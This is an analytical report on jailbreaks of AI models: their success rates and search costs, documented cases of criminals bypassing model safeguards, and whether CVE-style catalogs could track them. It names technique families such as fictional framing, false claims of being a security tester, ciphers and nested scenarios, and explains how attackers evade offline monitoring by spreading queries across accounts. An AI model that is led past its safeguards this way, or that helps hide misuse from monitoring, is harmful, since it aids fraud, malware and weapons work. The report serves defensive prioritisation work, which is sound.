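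The study covers small models without the separate classifiers that protect many commercial products, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences they found are statistically significant. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how Claude or GPT would perform. But the same problems of judging and counting arise with any model that answers in text. A useful record of a public jailbreak would include the model version, the date, the kind of task, the number of attempts and the judge. For example, "works on 5% of single attempts at writing malware, as judged by two experts" gives a developer more to act on than "confirmed working".

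### Old jailbreaks on new models

A software exploit keeps working on any unpatched machine, but a jailbreak may fail on a new model or after a change to the safeguards, so its maturity label can go out of date quickly. 0DIN tests its catalog of known jailbreaks on new models when they come out. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

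The drop is large enough to suggest real progress, but the last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall expected the number to rise once the model returned. Hall doesn't give the catalog's size or the number of tries per technique, so the counts can't be turned into rates. 0DIN sells this kind of testing, so it has a reason to stress that old jailbreaks still work, though it also credited Anthropic with the improvement.

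Timm and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit FAR.AI, tested two of the same models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a few weeks later and found no universal jailbreak for either. The results don't necessarily conflict. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal only if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in one field, and the only fields they tested were cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. 0DIN's scoring also covers subjects such as copyright and illegal drugs, and a technique can be worth cataloging without being universal. A developer that had to fix 91 "working" jailbreaks would need to know how many of them mattered.

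Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts using methods from public sources. If they are right, publishing a prompt makes it stop working sooner but may have a longer-lasting effect by teaching people the method. A developer that blocks only the published wording has probably fixed only part of the problem.

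Newer versions can also improve unevenly. When an expert chose the attacks, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 did no better overall in the other fields. A later version, Grok 4.7 High, ranks third in the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which the security company F5 bases on its own tests. The two sets of tests differ too much to measure how much Grok improved between these versions, but a jailbreak confirmed on Grok 4.5 needs to be retested on Grok 4.7 before anyone ranks it as a threat to the newer model.

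### The cost of finding one

One can ask how much effort an attacker needs to find any working jailbreak, rather than whether a particular jailbreak is public. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources, and wrote software to recombine them. The software generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester specified 500 more. The researchers first tested each combination on eight requests per field. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more, and they ran only the combinations that passed this second round on the full set of 72.

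| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

For the first two models, the cost is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Testing found none for the other two, so the researchers assumed that the pool could contain about three successes they had missed by chance, and calculated what an attacker would have to spend under that assumption.

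Dividing the total cost by the number of jailbreaks found makes each one look cheap when many are near-copies. The researchers also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one universal jailbreak, adjusting for near-copies. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, compared with $206 by the second method. The models rank in the same order under both methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

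The automated judge probably missed some successful jailbreaks. On 600 answers that human reviewers also labeled, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. Neither the judge nor the reviewers checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so a low price shows that the safeguards are easy to bypass, but not that the attacker gains much.

A high price doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to jailbreak either. OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute's testers often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, yet FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because they cost too much to run at this scale, whereas a skilled person adapts all the time.

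The time a jailbreak takes is another possible measure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in the UK institute's testing, getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the testers eventually broke every system they tried. Hours of expert work are harder to reproduce than an automated search, but closer to what a determined attacker would face.

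The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported an estimated 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, and a 5.7% chance for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% for Gemini 4 Neon.

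A public contest that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27 suggests that attempts are far from independent. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% depending on the model. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, a person who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up early, but skill and the choice of technique probably explain much of the difference. The average rate understates the chance of success for someone who has copied an effective prompt and may overstate it for a beginner without one.

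Cost and break rates describe a model's defenses as a whole. They help a developer decide whether to invest in better safeguards, but not which of twenty reported jailbreaks to fix first. To decide that, the developer needs each technique's maturity stage and its success rate on the current model.

### Does publication lead to misuse?

For software, Akhoundali and colleagues found that known exploitation was much more common among flaws with their own GitHub project. That doesn't prove that publishing code causes attacks, because people also write code for flaws that were already attractive to attackers, but it does justify giving such flaws higher priority.

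The best-known study of public jailbreaks, *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from a popular family of prompts that told ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. The researchers identified 131 communities of prompt writers and 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts succeeded on about 95% of test questions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for more than 240 days.

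So a public prompt could remain effective for months, and some people worked hard to keep theirs effective. But the researchers supplied the harmful test questions themselves and did not observe what people who copied the prompts asked. Many may have wanted crude jokes or fiction that the model would otherwise refuse. The models are also several generations old.

The newer evidence is also about opportunity. According to FAR.AI's summary, a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with an ordinary web search. Those attacks worked on two leading models in July 2026, so public knowledge still helps an attacker who picks a weakly defended model. Neither FAR.AI nor 0DIN tracked whether criminals used the techniques. Confirmed malicious cases exist, but to measure the same link for jailbreaks, researchers would need to match a count of those cases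 with the dates when the techniques became public.

Even a sharp rise in use after publication would be hard to interpret, because researchers and curious users try out new jailbreaks, as they did with Log4Shell. Publication also gives the developer the exact text to test a fix against. For hosted models, publication therefore brings more users to the jailbreak but also speeds up the fix, and it isn't clear which effect matters more.

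FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a shared bypass can keep working indefinitely. The developer can use a report of the bypass only to improve its next model. On a hosted model, a working public prompt for a dangerous task probably deserves an early fix even without signs of misuse, because anyone can use it and the developer already has what it needs to reproduce the problem. If a public prompt works only on harmless requests, the fix can wait.

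### A jailbreak that stays secret

In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld the technique. The claim doesn't fit any stage of the scale, because outsiders could not rebuild the jailbreak without the technique, and the claim was a public announcement, not a private report that a developer had reproduced.

In June, Pliny made the disputed claim about Fable 5 and, SecurityWeek reports, published several screenshots to support it. Pliny's track record makes the claim hard to dismiss but doesn't confirm it. Screenshots show an answer, but not how many attempts it took, whether the answer was correct or whether a weaker model could have produced it.

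CVSS offers two values for such a case, Unreported and Not Defined, and neither works well for jailbreaks. A developer who chose Unreported would be ignoring a plausible warning. CVSS scores Not Defined as the worst case, so anyone could push a claim to the top of a developer's list by posting about it.

The developer would do better to record the technique as claimed but unverified, outside the five stages, and ask for a demonstration. It could choose several requests and have Pliny return the answers without explaining the method. Success on most of them would be much stronger evidence than screenshots. On a hosted model, the demonstration could still reveal the method, because the prompts pass through the developer's systems. A jailbreaker who wants to keep a technique secret has a reason to refuse, so a refusal shouldn't count as proof that the claim is false.

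If the demonstration succeeded and the developer recovered the prompts, the technique would count as privately reported, and the developer could rank it against other findings. Without the prompts, the developer would know that a serious flaw existed but would have nothing specific to fix. It could still assign testers to look for similar techniques and prepare to respond quickly to a leak, which would move the technique to "working prompt public" within hours.

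## What is known about malicious use of jailbreaks, and who can see it?

A developer with twenty reported jailbreaks would like to know which ones criminals are using. If a jailbreak prompt is public, people could misuse it, but that doesn't show that anyone has. Evidence of actual misuse comes mostly from what AI companies publish about accounts they have banned, and the companies rarely separate jailbreaks from other kinds of misuse.

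### Four meanings of "exploited"

A person who calls a jailbreak "exploited" could mean any of four things:

- Someone attempted it, by sending a prompt meant to get past the safeguards.
- It worked, and the model gave an answer that the safeguards should have blocked.
- The person using it had a harmful purpose, such as fraud or a break-in.
- The answer contributed to actual harm.

Curious users and researchers make many of the jailbreak attempts and get many of the answers, so a ranking of jailbreaks can reverse depending on what counts as exploitation. The numbers in this example are invented.

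| In one month | A trick popular on social media | A technique that criminals trade |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 200 |
| Successful bypasses | 2,000 | 150 |
| Successful bypasses with a harmful purpose | 20 | 120 |
| Cases of known harm | 0 | 3 |

A developer would fix the popular trick first if it counted attempts or bypasses, and the criminals' technique first if it counted harmful purposes or known harm.

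Counts of bypasses can be huge without any sign of harm. The 157,308 breaks in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest presumably came almost entirely from people trying to win it. The number also depends on how much a person must achieve to be counted. Anthropic once challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 participants succeeded on the first question, but only four succeeded on all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average.

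Software definitions of exploitation don't help much with jailbreaks. CISA counts a failed attack on a decoy machine as exploitation, which makes sense because the same exploit may succeed on the next machine. A hosted model usually has the same safeguards for everyone, so a failed attempt mostly shows that the safeguards held, although a persistent attacker may get through later. CISA also requires that the attacker lacked the owner's permission, but this would not separate criminals from people who jailbreak a chatbot for fun, because both usually lack it.

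The most useful evidence for deciding which jailbreaks to fix is probably a successful bypass by someone with a harmful purpose. Proof of harm would be stronger, but it comes late or not at all.

### The best-documented cases

A case of misuse can help rank jailbreaks only if the attackers needed a jailbreak and somebody identified the technique. Outsiders can use the case only if they can match the technique to one they already know.

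| Case | Did it need a jailbreak? | Did investigators identify the technique? | Could an outsider match it to a known one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse | Unknown | Not in the published analysis | No |
| Espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Only to a broad type |
| Storm-2139, a network that resold access to AI services | Yes, along with stolen credentials | Microsoft identified the tools' developers | Possibly, with a copy of the tools |
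| State-linked groups that used Google's Gemini | In some cases | Yes, and Google published a sample prompt | Only to a broad type |
| PROMPTSPY, malware that consults Gemini | Apparently | Yes, from the malware's code | Yes, with a copy of the malware |
| Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT | Probably not | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models | Yes, in a broad sense | Yes | Only from OpenAI's description |

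The largest of these datasets comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized what each account did, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of how hackers operate. This produced 13,873 observations. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Anthropic judged all 832 accounts malicious, but the 54 probably came closest to actual harm, because someone who needs help moving through a network has usually broken into it already.

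Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person poses, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. Because they added these components instead of multiplying them, a person who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a score. This suits a developer that wants to act before anyone is hurt. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, and the score draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers. The trend is therefore better evidence about the accounts Anthropic noticed than about criminals in general.

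None of these figures counts jailbreaks. A person can break Anthropic's rules without getting past any safeguard, for instance by asking for ordinary-looking code and then using it in an attack. The analysis is useful for training classifiers because it shows which kinds of hacking people want help with, but a developer could not use it to decide which of two reported jailbreaks to fix first.

The espionage campaign is much stronger evidence, but about a single case. A state-linked group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools and had it carry out many stages of the attacks by itself. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum score of 100. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the group had jailbroken Claude. The case therefore meets all four meanings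 of "exploited". In the cases that Anthropic and Google have described, the attackers mostly told the model a false story about who was asking and why. Outsiders can identify the broad type of jailbreak from these descriptions, but they can't tell whether the group copied a public prompt or wrote its own.

Criminals have also sold jailbreaks as part of a service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139. Members used customers' credentials exposed in public sources to enter accounts with access to AI services, including Microsoft's own. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) explains that they then got past the safeguards and sold access, along with instructions for making prohibited images such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Information Security Buzz divides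 the network into creators who built the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who made the images. On the maturity scale for jailbreaks, these tools would count as both packaged and seen in malicious use.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four of them two months later. CyberScoop reports that the company had identified two more in the United States and was preparing criminal referrals. These are Microsoft's allegations, but a defendant can challenge them in court, which is more scrutiny than most misuse reports get. The case also shows that account records can mislead, because the network used stolen credentials and its prohibited requests came from legitimate customers' accounts.

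*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes several state-linked groups that used Gemini, Google's model, to look for software vulnerabilities. Google published one of the false stories the attackers told Gemini and classified the method as "LLM Jailbreak" in MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. That category covers jailbreaks in general, so it doesn't show which jailbreak the attackers used. Google didn't report how often the stories worked. It wrote that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing the core security logic of leading models. Its analysts had earlier seen state-linked groups try public jailbreak prompts on Gemini without success.

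PROMPTSPY is an unusual case because outsiders could recover the jailbreak. This Android malware sends a description of the screen to Gemini and follows the model's instructions on where to tap. Its makers stored the prompt in the malware's code, including the part meant to get past Gemini's safety filters. The security company ESET first identified the malware, and anyone with a copy can read the prompt and test it. The prompt is good evidence of a harmful purpose, but by itself it doesn't show that anyone lost anything.

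Serious misuse may not involve a jailbreak at all. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5 for impact, and that it was the first operation at that level OpenAI had disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, which looks like office work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to make fake leaked documents. The one restriction they clearly evaded was OpenAI's ban on users in Russia, and they did it with VPNs, which hide a user's location. Counting every such operation as an exploited jailbreak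 would overstate how much jailbreaks matter.

A week earlier, OpenAI had reported a different kind of bypass in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The operators manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models to extract the hidden reasoning the models produce before answering. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) puts the total number of accounts at more than 15,000. The bypass fits a broad definition of a jailbreak because the operators got past a safeguard by manipulating a model, although the safeguard protected OpenAI's technology rather than the public. It is also one of the few cases where a developer has publicly linked a specific bypass to large-scale use.

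### Who can see a jailbreak in use

An attack on software crosses networks and reaches machines that belong to many people. EPSS draws on sensors run by several organizations, VulnCheck has its own decoys, and victims call in specialists to find out how attackers got in. If one of these observers misses or exaggerates an attack, another may correct the error.

When someone jailbreaks a hosted model, normally only the user and the company that runs the model can see the conversation, though a business that builds a product on the model may also have a copy. The company that runs the model is usually its developer, but it can also be a cloud provider, as in the Storm-2139 case. The attacker's later targets see at most the result, such as a convincing email or a piece of malware.

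Investigators can sometimes tell from an exploit that AI helped create it, but that may not show whether anyone used a jailbreak. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an exploit that criminals had planned to use widely. Its analysts were highly confident that an AI model had helped create it, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. They didn't think the model was Gemini, but they didn't say which model it was. Without knowing the model, nobody can tell whether the criminals had to jailbreak it or which company should repair it.

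Attackers' mistakes also provide evidence. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google's investigators found an exposed server with a system that compared software before and after a patch to find the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims and was connected to several leading hosted models and to models that ran locally. This is strong evidence of AI-assisted harm, but a list of connected models doesn't show which one wrote a given exploit or whether it had to be tricked into doing so.

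When a person runs a downloaded model on private hardware, no company keeps a record of the conversation. The developer of an open-weight model therefore learns almost nothing about how people misuse it, unless someone seizes a computer or leaves a server open. Attackers can also use other people's hardware. SecurityBrief US describes an intrusion in which the attacker entered a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services and requested more graphics processors. The victim might notice the charges on the bill, which wouldn't include the prompts.

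Even a developer that monitors its own model well may see only part of an operation. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that more and more of the attackers it banned seemed to be using several companies' models. One group, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that were apparently meant for other companies' video generators. In such a case, one company may receive the request that reveals the purpose while another receives the jailbreak. Resellers also hide users from developers. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that underground services such as Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models. In its records, a developer may see all the criminals using such a service as a single customer.

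Developers also look for jailbreaks outside their own systems. Anthropic hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. These companies can learn that someone is selling a technique, perhaps before anyone at Anthropic has seen it. A sale suggests that buyers expect to use the technique, but it doesn't show what they do with it.

### What monitoring misses

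Besides the safety classifiers that block answers as they are written, some developers run offline monitoring, in which a more powerful classifier checks stored conversations later. This classifier can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting. Offline monitoring is the closest thing a developer has to a network of sensors for detecting exploitation. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could show which jailbreaks people were using and how quickly they were finding new ones.

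A jailbreak may evade the monitoring as well as the safeguards, so that the conversation is in the records but isn't flagged for review. Suppose that in one month people use a crude jailbreak maliciously 100 times and a careful one 1,000 times, and the monitoring flags 80% of the crude jailbreak's uses and 5% of the careful one's. The developer sees 80 cases of the crude jailbreak and 50 of the careful one, so it fixes the crude one first, even though people use the careful one maliciously ten times as often.

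If the developer knew the two detection rates, it could correct the counts by dividing each by its rate: 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 and 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000. Anthropic, which pays outside testers to break its safeguards, wrote that it would run its monitoring on their conversations to see how often the monitoring caught them. This would give a detection rate for techniques that testers know. The developer would still have to guess the rate for techniques that only criminals know, which its monitoring may well be worst at catching. Software sensors also miss unfamiliar attacks, but a victim may still notice the break-in and report it.

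Developers have more chances to detect someone who uses a jailbreak repeatedly. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If monitoring has a 5% chance of flagging each of 30 conversations, and each detection is independent of the others, it will flag at least one conversation 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). But the detections are probably not independent, because whatever keeps one conversation from being flagged is likely to work in later ones too.

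Attackers can also split their activity across accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked groups using tools that pool accounts from several AI companies, and testing a script that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. If an attacker spreads 30 conversations over 30 accounts, the developer might ban one account and never connect it with the other 29. Google recommends looking for the network traffic of these pooling tools, which could link the accounts even when each conversation seems harmless.

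As a result, a developer's records probably overrepresent careless attackers relative to careful ones. They also include many researchers and hobbyists, who have little reason to hide. If the records show no malicious use of a technique, criminals may be ignoring it, or the monitoring may be unable to detect it. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by having testers use the technique and checking whether the monitoring detects it.

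### How long the records last

A developer can review past conversations only if it has stored them. Anthropic requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it store their data for 30 days. In June 2026, Anthropic explained that it needs the data to research and fix jailbreaks, and admitted that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". Customers have reason to object, because a law firm or hospital may put confidential records into a conversation, and thieves could steal any stored copy or a court could demand it.

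When a researcher reports a new jailbreak, a developer that has retained past conversations can search them for earlier uses and check whether any had a harmful purpose. This would provide evidence of exploitation for that technique, much as the KEV catalog lists software flaws known to have been exploited. The search might miss reworded versions, but it could still distinguish a technique that only its discoverer has used from one that is already spreading.

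Thirty days is short compared with how long misuse can go unnoticed. The earliest activity that OpenAI found in the distillation campaign dates from the first week of July 2026, and the company announced its findings on September 30. Suppose a developer with a 30-day limit discovers a jailbreak 90 days after criminals start using it. The records of the first 60 days are gone unless the developer had already flagged and saved those conversations. The developer would not know when the use began or how many of the early users succeeded. Evidence that attackers are exploiting a software flaw often takes months to appear. If evidence of jailbreak use is similarly slow to appear, a 30-day window would often miss the beginning of the misuse.

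Keeping conversations for longer would preserve more evidence, but developers would also be storing more private conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Privacy also limits what a developer can publish. Guru and colleagues anonymized their data so that readers could not identify the people behind the accounts. Publishing a full transcript would let outsiders check a claim about a jailbreak, but it might expose victims' information and would teach readers the technique.

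Finding malicious use doesn't guarantee a faster fix. In 2025 Anthropic listed several factors that would determine how it responds to a jailbreak, including whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, what the response would cost and how much it would disrupt legitimate users. It estimated that adjusting its classifiers could often take one to ten days. Anthropic didn't list observed malicious use as a factor, but it presented the list as incomplete and had said its monitoring was partly meant to find jailbreaks in use.

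### How far to trust developers' reports

Developers choose which cases to publish, and they have more reason to publish one that makes them look vigilant, such as catching a spy ring, than one that makes them look inattentive, such as missing a jailbreak for a year. Some reports also accuse competitors. OpenAI linked part of the distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

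Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning narrow jailbreak with a harmful result. But disclosures come mostly from researchers, who don't use their jailbreaks to commit crimes, and criminals don't report theirs. So although the statement is good evidence about what researchers had found, it is weak evidence about what criminals were doing.

Still, these reports are almost the only direct evidence for hosted models. Outsiders can study malware, exposed servers and court filings, but these reveal a jailbreak only by chance. A developer who ignored the reports because they are selective would be left guessing which techniques attackers find useful. If a company publishes only its most impressive cases, readers can't use them to estimate how common malicious jailbreaking is or whether it is growing. But one well-documented case is enough to show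 that a technique works for criminals, and a developer can use that to decide what to fix next without knowing how many cases there are in total.

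## Could a catalog or forecast of exploited jailbreaks be built?

CISA lists a software flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Jailbreaks have no agreed identifiers, and most evidence of their misuse is in AI companies' private records. Developers could probably get around both problems well enough to keep a restricted catalog. A forecast like EPSS would be much harder to build because it would have to be trained on many confirmed cases, and public reports identify the jailbreak technique in only a few cases.

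### When two prompts are the same jailbreak

A CVE identifier refers to a flaw in a product, and the flaw stays the same however many exploits people write for it. With a jailbreak, people see the exploit, which is a prompt that anyone can reword. If a developer collected five prompts that worked on its model, some might be rewordings of the same one.

| Prompt | Technique | Safeguard with the weakness | Outcome |
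|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presents the request as part of a novel | Refusal training | Malware |
| 2 | Same as prompt 1, translated into French | Refusal training | Malware |
| 3 | Uses the same novel for a different request | Refusal training | Phishing emails |
| 4 | Claims falsely that the user is a security tester | Refusal training | Malware |
| 5 | Hides the request in a cipher | Safety classifier | Malware |

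A catalog that identified jailbreaks by exact text would list five. Grouping them by technique would leave three, because prompts 1, 2 and 3 all rely on the novel. Grouping by safeguard would leave two, one covering prompt 5 and the other covering the rest. Grouping by outcome would also leave two, one covering prompt 3 and the other covering the rest.

Exact text is the easiest to check. Two companies could exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from a text, to compare prompts without revealing them. But changing one letter changes the hash, so every small rewording would count as a new jailbreak.

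Outcome matters for severity, but classifying jailbreaks by outcome groups together techniques that need different fixes. A fix for prompt 1 would probably not affect prompt 5, although both produce malware. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by how they work and, separately, by which of eleven kinds of harmful content the attacker wants, because an attacker can use one technique to seek any of them.

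Grouping by safeguard comes closest to how software identifiers work. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organizations that issue identifiers should ask whether two flaws are "independently fixable" and give them a single identifier if they can't tell. A developer could run this test on jailbreaks by retraining its safeguards on prompt 1 and checking whether prompt 4 still works. But only the developer can do this, it learns the answer only after making the fix, and another company's fix might group the same prompts differently. A jailbreak that works on a product with several layers of safeguards has got past all of them, so there may be no single safeguard to name.

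Outsiders can recognize a family of jailbreak techniques even when the prompts are reworded or translated, but it is hard to decide how broad each family should be. MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has one entry for all jailbreaks of language models. AVID, a public database of AI failures, has more than sixty jailbreak reports from early 2026 alone. Three of them are titled "Story Teller", "Screenplay Deception" and "Show Character Role-Playing", and reviewers could reasonably count them as three techniques or one.

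A catalog can tolerate some disagreement of this kind. It could identify each entry by its technique family, record models and outcomes in separate fields, and keep known prompts as samples. If reviewers later found that one entry covered two unrelated techniques, they could split it. The CVE Program already lets issuers merge and split identifiers.

### Model behavior under the CVE rules

Giving jailbreaks CVE identifiers would be simpler, but it is unclear whether the current rules allow it. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that attackers can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and its definition also mentions violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak usually doesn't expose anyone's data or take a service offline, but it does violate the developer's policy. Whether it qualifies may therefore depend on whether rules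 about what a model will write count as security policy.

One rule seems to count against classifying jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection method generally does not qualify as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. The rule doesn't mention AI safeguards, but safety classifiers seem to be inherently imperfect in this sense, because their developers admit that the classifiers miss some harmful requests.

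Other rules make it easier to get an identifier. Issuers may not refuse one only because a product uses AI. They should accept a supplier's own judgment that a vulnerability exists, and they should assign an identifier if they cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort. A developer that wanted CVE identifiers for its most serious jailbreaks could probably get them.

OpenAI issues CVE identifiers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them through other channels (OpenAI, 2025). The company also generally does not reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers, so a jailbreak of a hosted OpenAI model would generally fall outside the policy even without the jailbreak exclusion.

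NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends a similar position with two tests. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem in this particular model, instead of restating that all models are open to a kind of attack. NVIDIA concludes that nearly every attack on a model, including jailbreak prompts, fails these tests. Its one likely exception is a model that somebody has deliberately corrupted during training, because the corrupted model is a specific file that users can track and replace. The program's own AI working group seems to lean the same way, since it stressed when presenting draft guidance to the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications built around models.

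A list of exploited jailbreaks would largely avoid NVIDIA's valid objection that an identifier meaning "this model can be jailbroken" would be uninformative. Even if every model is vulnerable to false stories about who the user is, a developer would still want to know which stories criminals are using successfully on its own model.

Ordinary flaws in AI software fit the existing system well. For example, CISA's catalog includes CVE-2025-34291, a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. A malicious web page could use the flaw to take over a user's Langflow account and run code on the server. Langflow has version numbers, so its users can check whether they have the flaw. Two consecutive AVID records show how jailbreaks differ. AVID-2026-R0058 describes another Langflow flaw, which has a CVE identifier. AVID-2026-R0059 describes a jailbreak that works on several companies'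 models, and the only identifier in its title is AVID's own number.

Identifiers at least make counting possible. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs and puts the exploitation risk at 4.2%. Nobody could calculate an equivalent figure for jailbreaks without first agreeing on what to count. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that the lack of identifiers also makes AI problems slower to fix once discovered. Both companies sell security services, but the argument for identifiers doesn't depend on their data.

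### Existing databases

CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon center, has assigned its own numbers to jailbreaks. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published in January, covered one product. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published in April, described two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' products with almost the same wording. One of them, called "Inception", places an imaginary scenario inside another. CERT/CC listed eight products affected by Inception and seven affected by the other jailbreak.

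CERT/CC gave both jailbreaks one number, VU#667211, and the machine-readable version of its note lists no CVE identifier for either. Under the CVE rules, products that don't share the vulnerable code should normally get separate identifiers, so Inception alone might have needed several. CERT/CC's approach is more convenient for jailbreaks, because developers can use one number to confirm that they are all discussing the same technique.

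The status information in the April note is less helpful because it doesn't show which companies fixed which jailbreaks. DeepSeek replied that it considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The note gives its status as "Not Affected" but includes its product in the list of affected ones. The other six companies have the status "Unknown" and no statement, although CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but warned that the risk was higher because they worked across several products. It reported no case of misuse.

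The ATLAS entry for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, is too broad to use for ranking them. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Jailbreak* defines the technique to include even modifying a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. ATLAS now records how mature a technique is, and Cunningham (2026) reports that users can filter by this, but all jailbreaks under the entry share one rating. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that reuses ATLAS data, lists that rating as "demonstrated", a level below use by real attackers. This looks out of date, since Google has classified the methods of state-linked groups under the same entry.

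AVID is much more specific, and its *Database* distinguishes a report of one occurrence from a vulnerability, a failure that keeps recurring. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced 277 new reports, some from 0DIN's jailbreak tests. AVID has paused adding vulnerability records because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. It grades reports by the quality of the measurement, from a handful of examples up to a statistical test, so a jailbreak can reach the top grade even if no criminal has used it.

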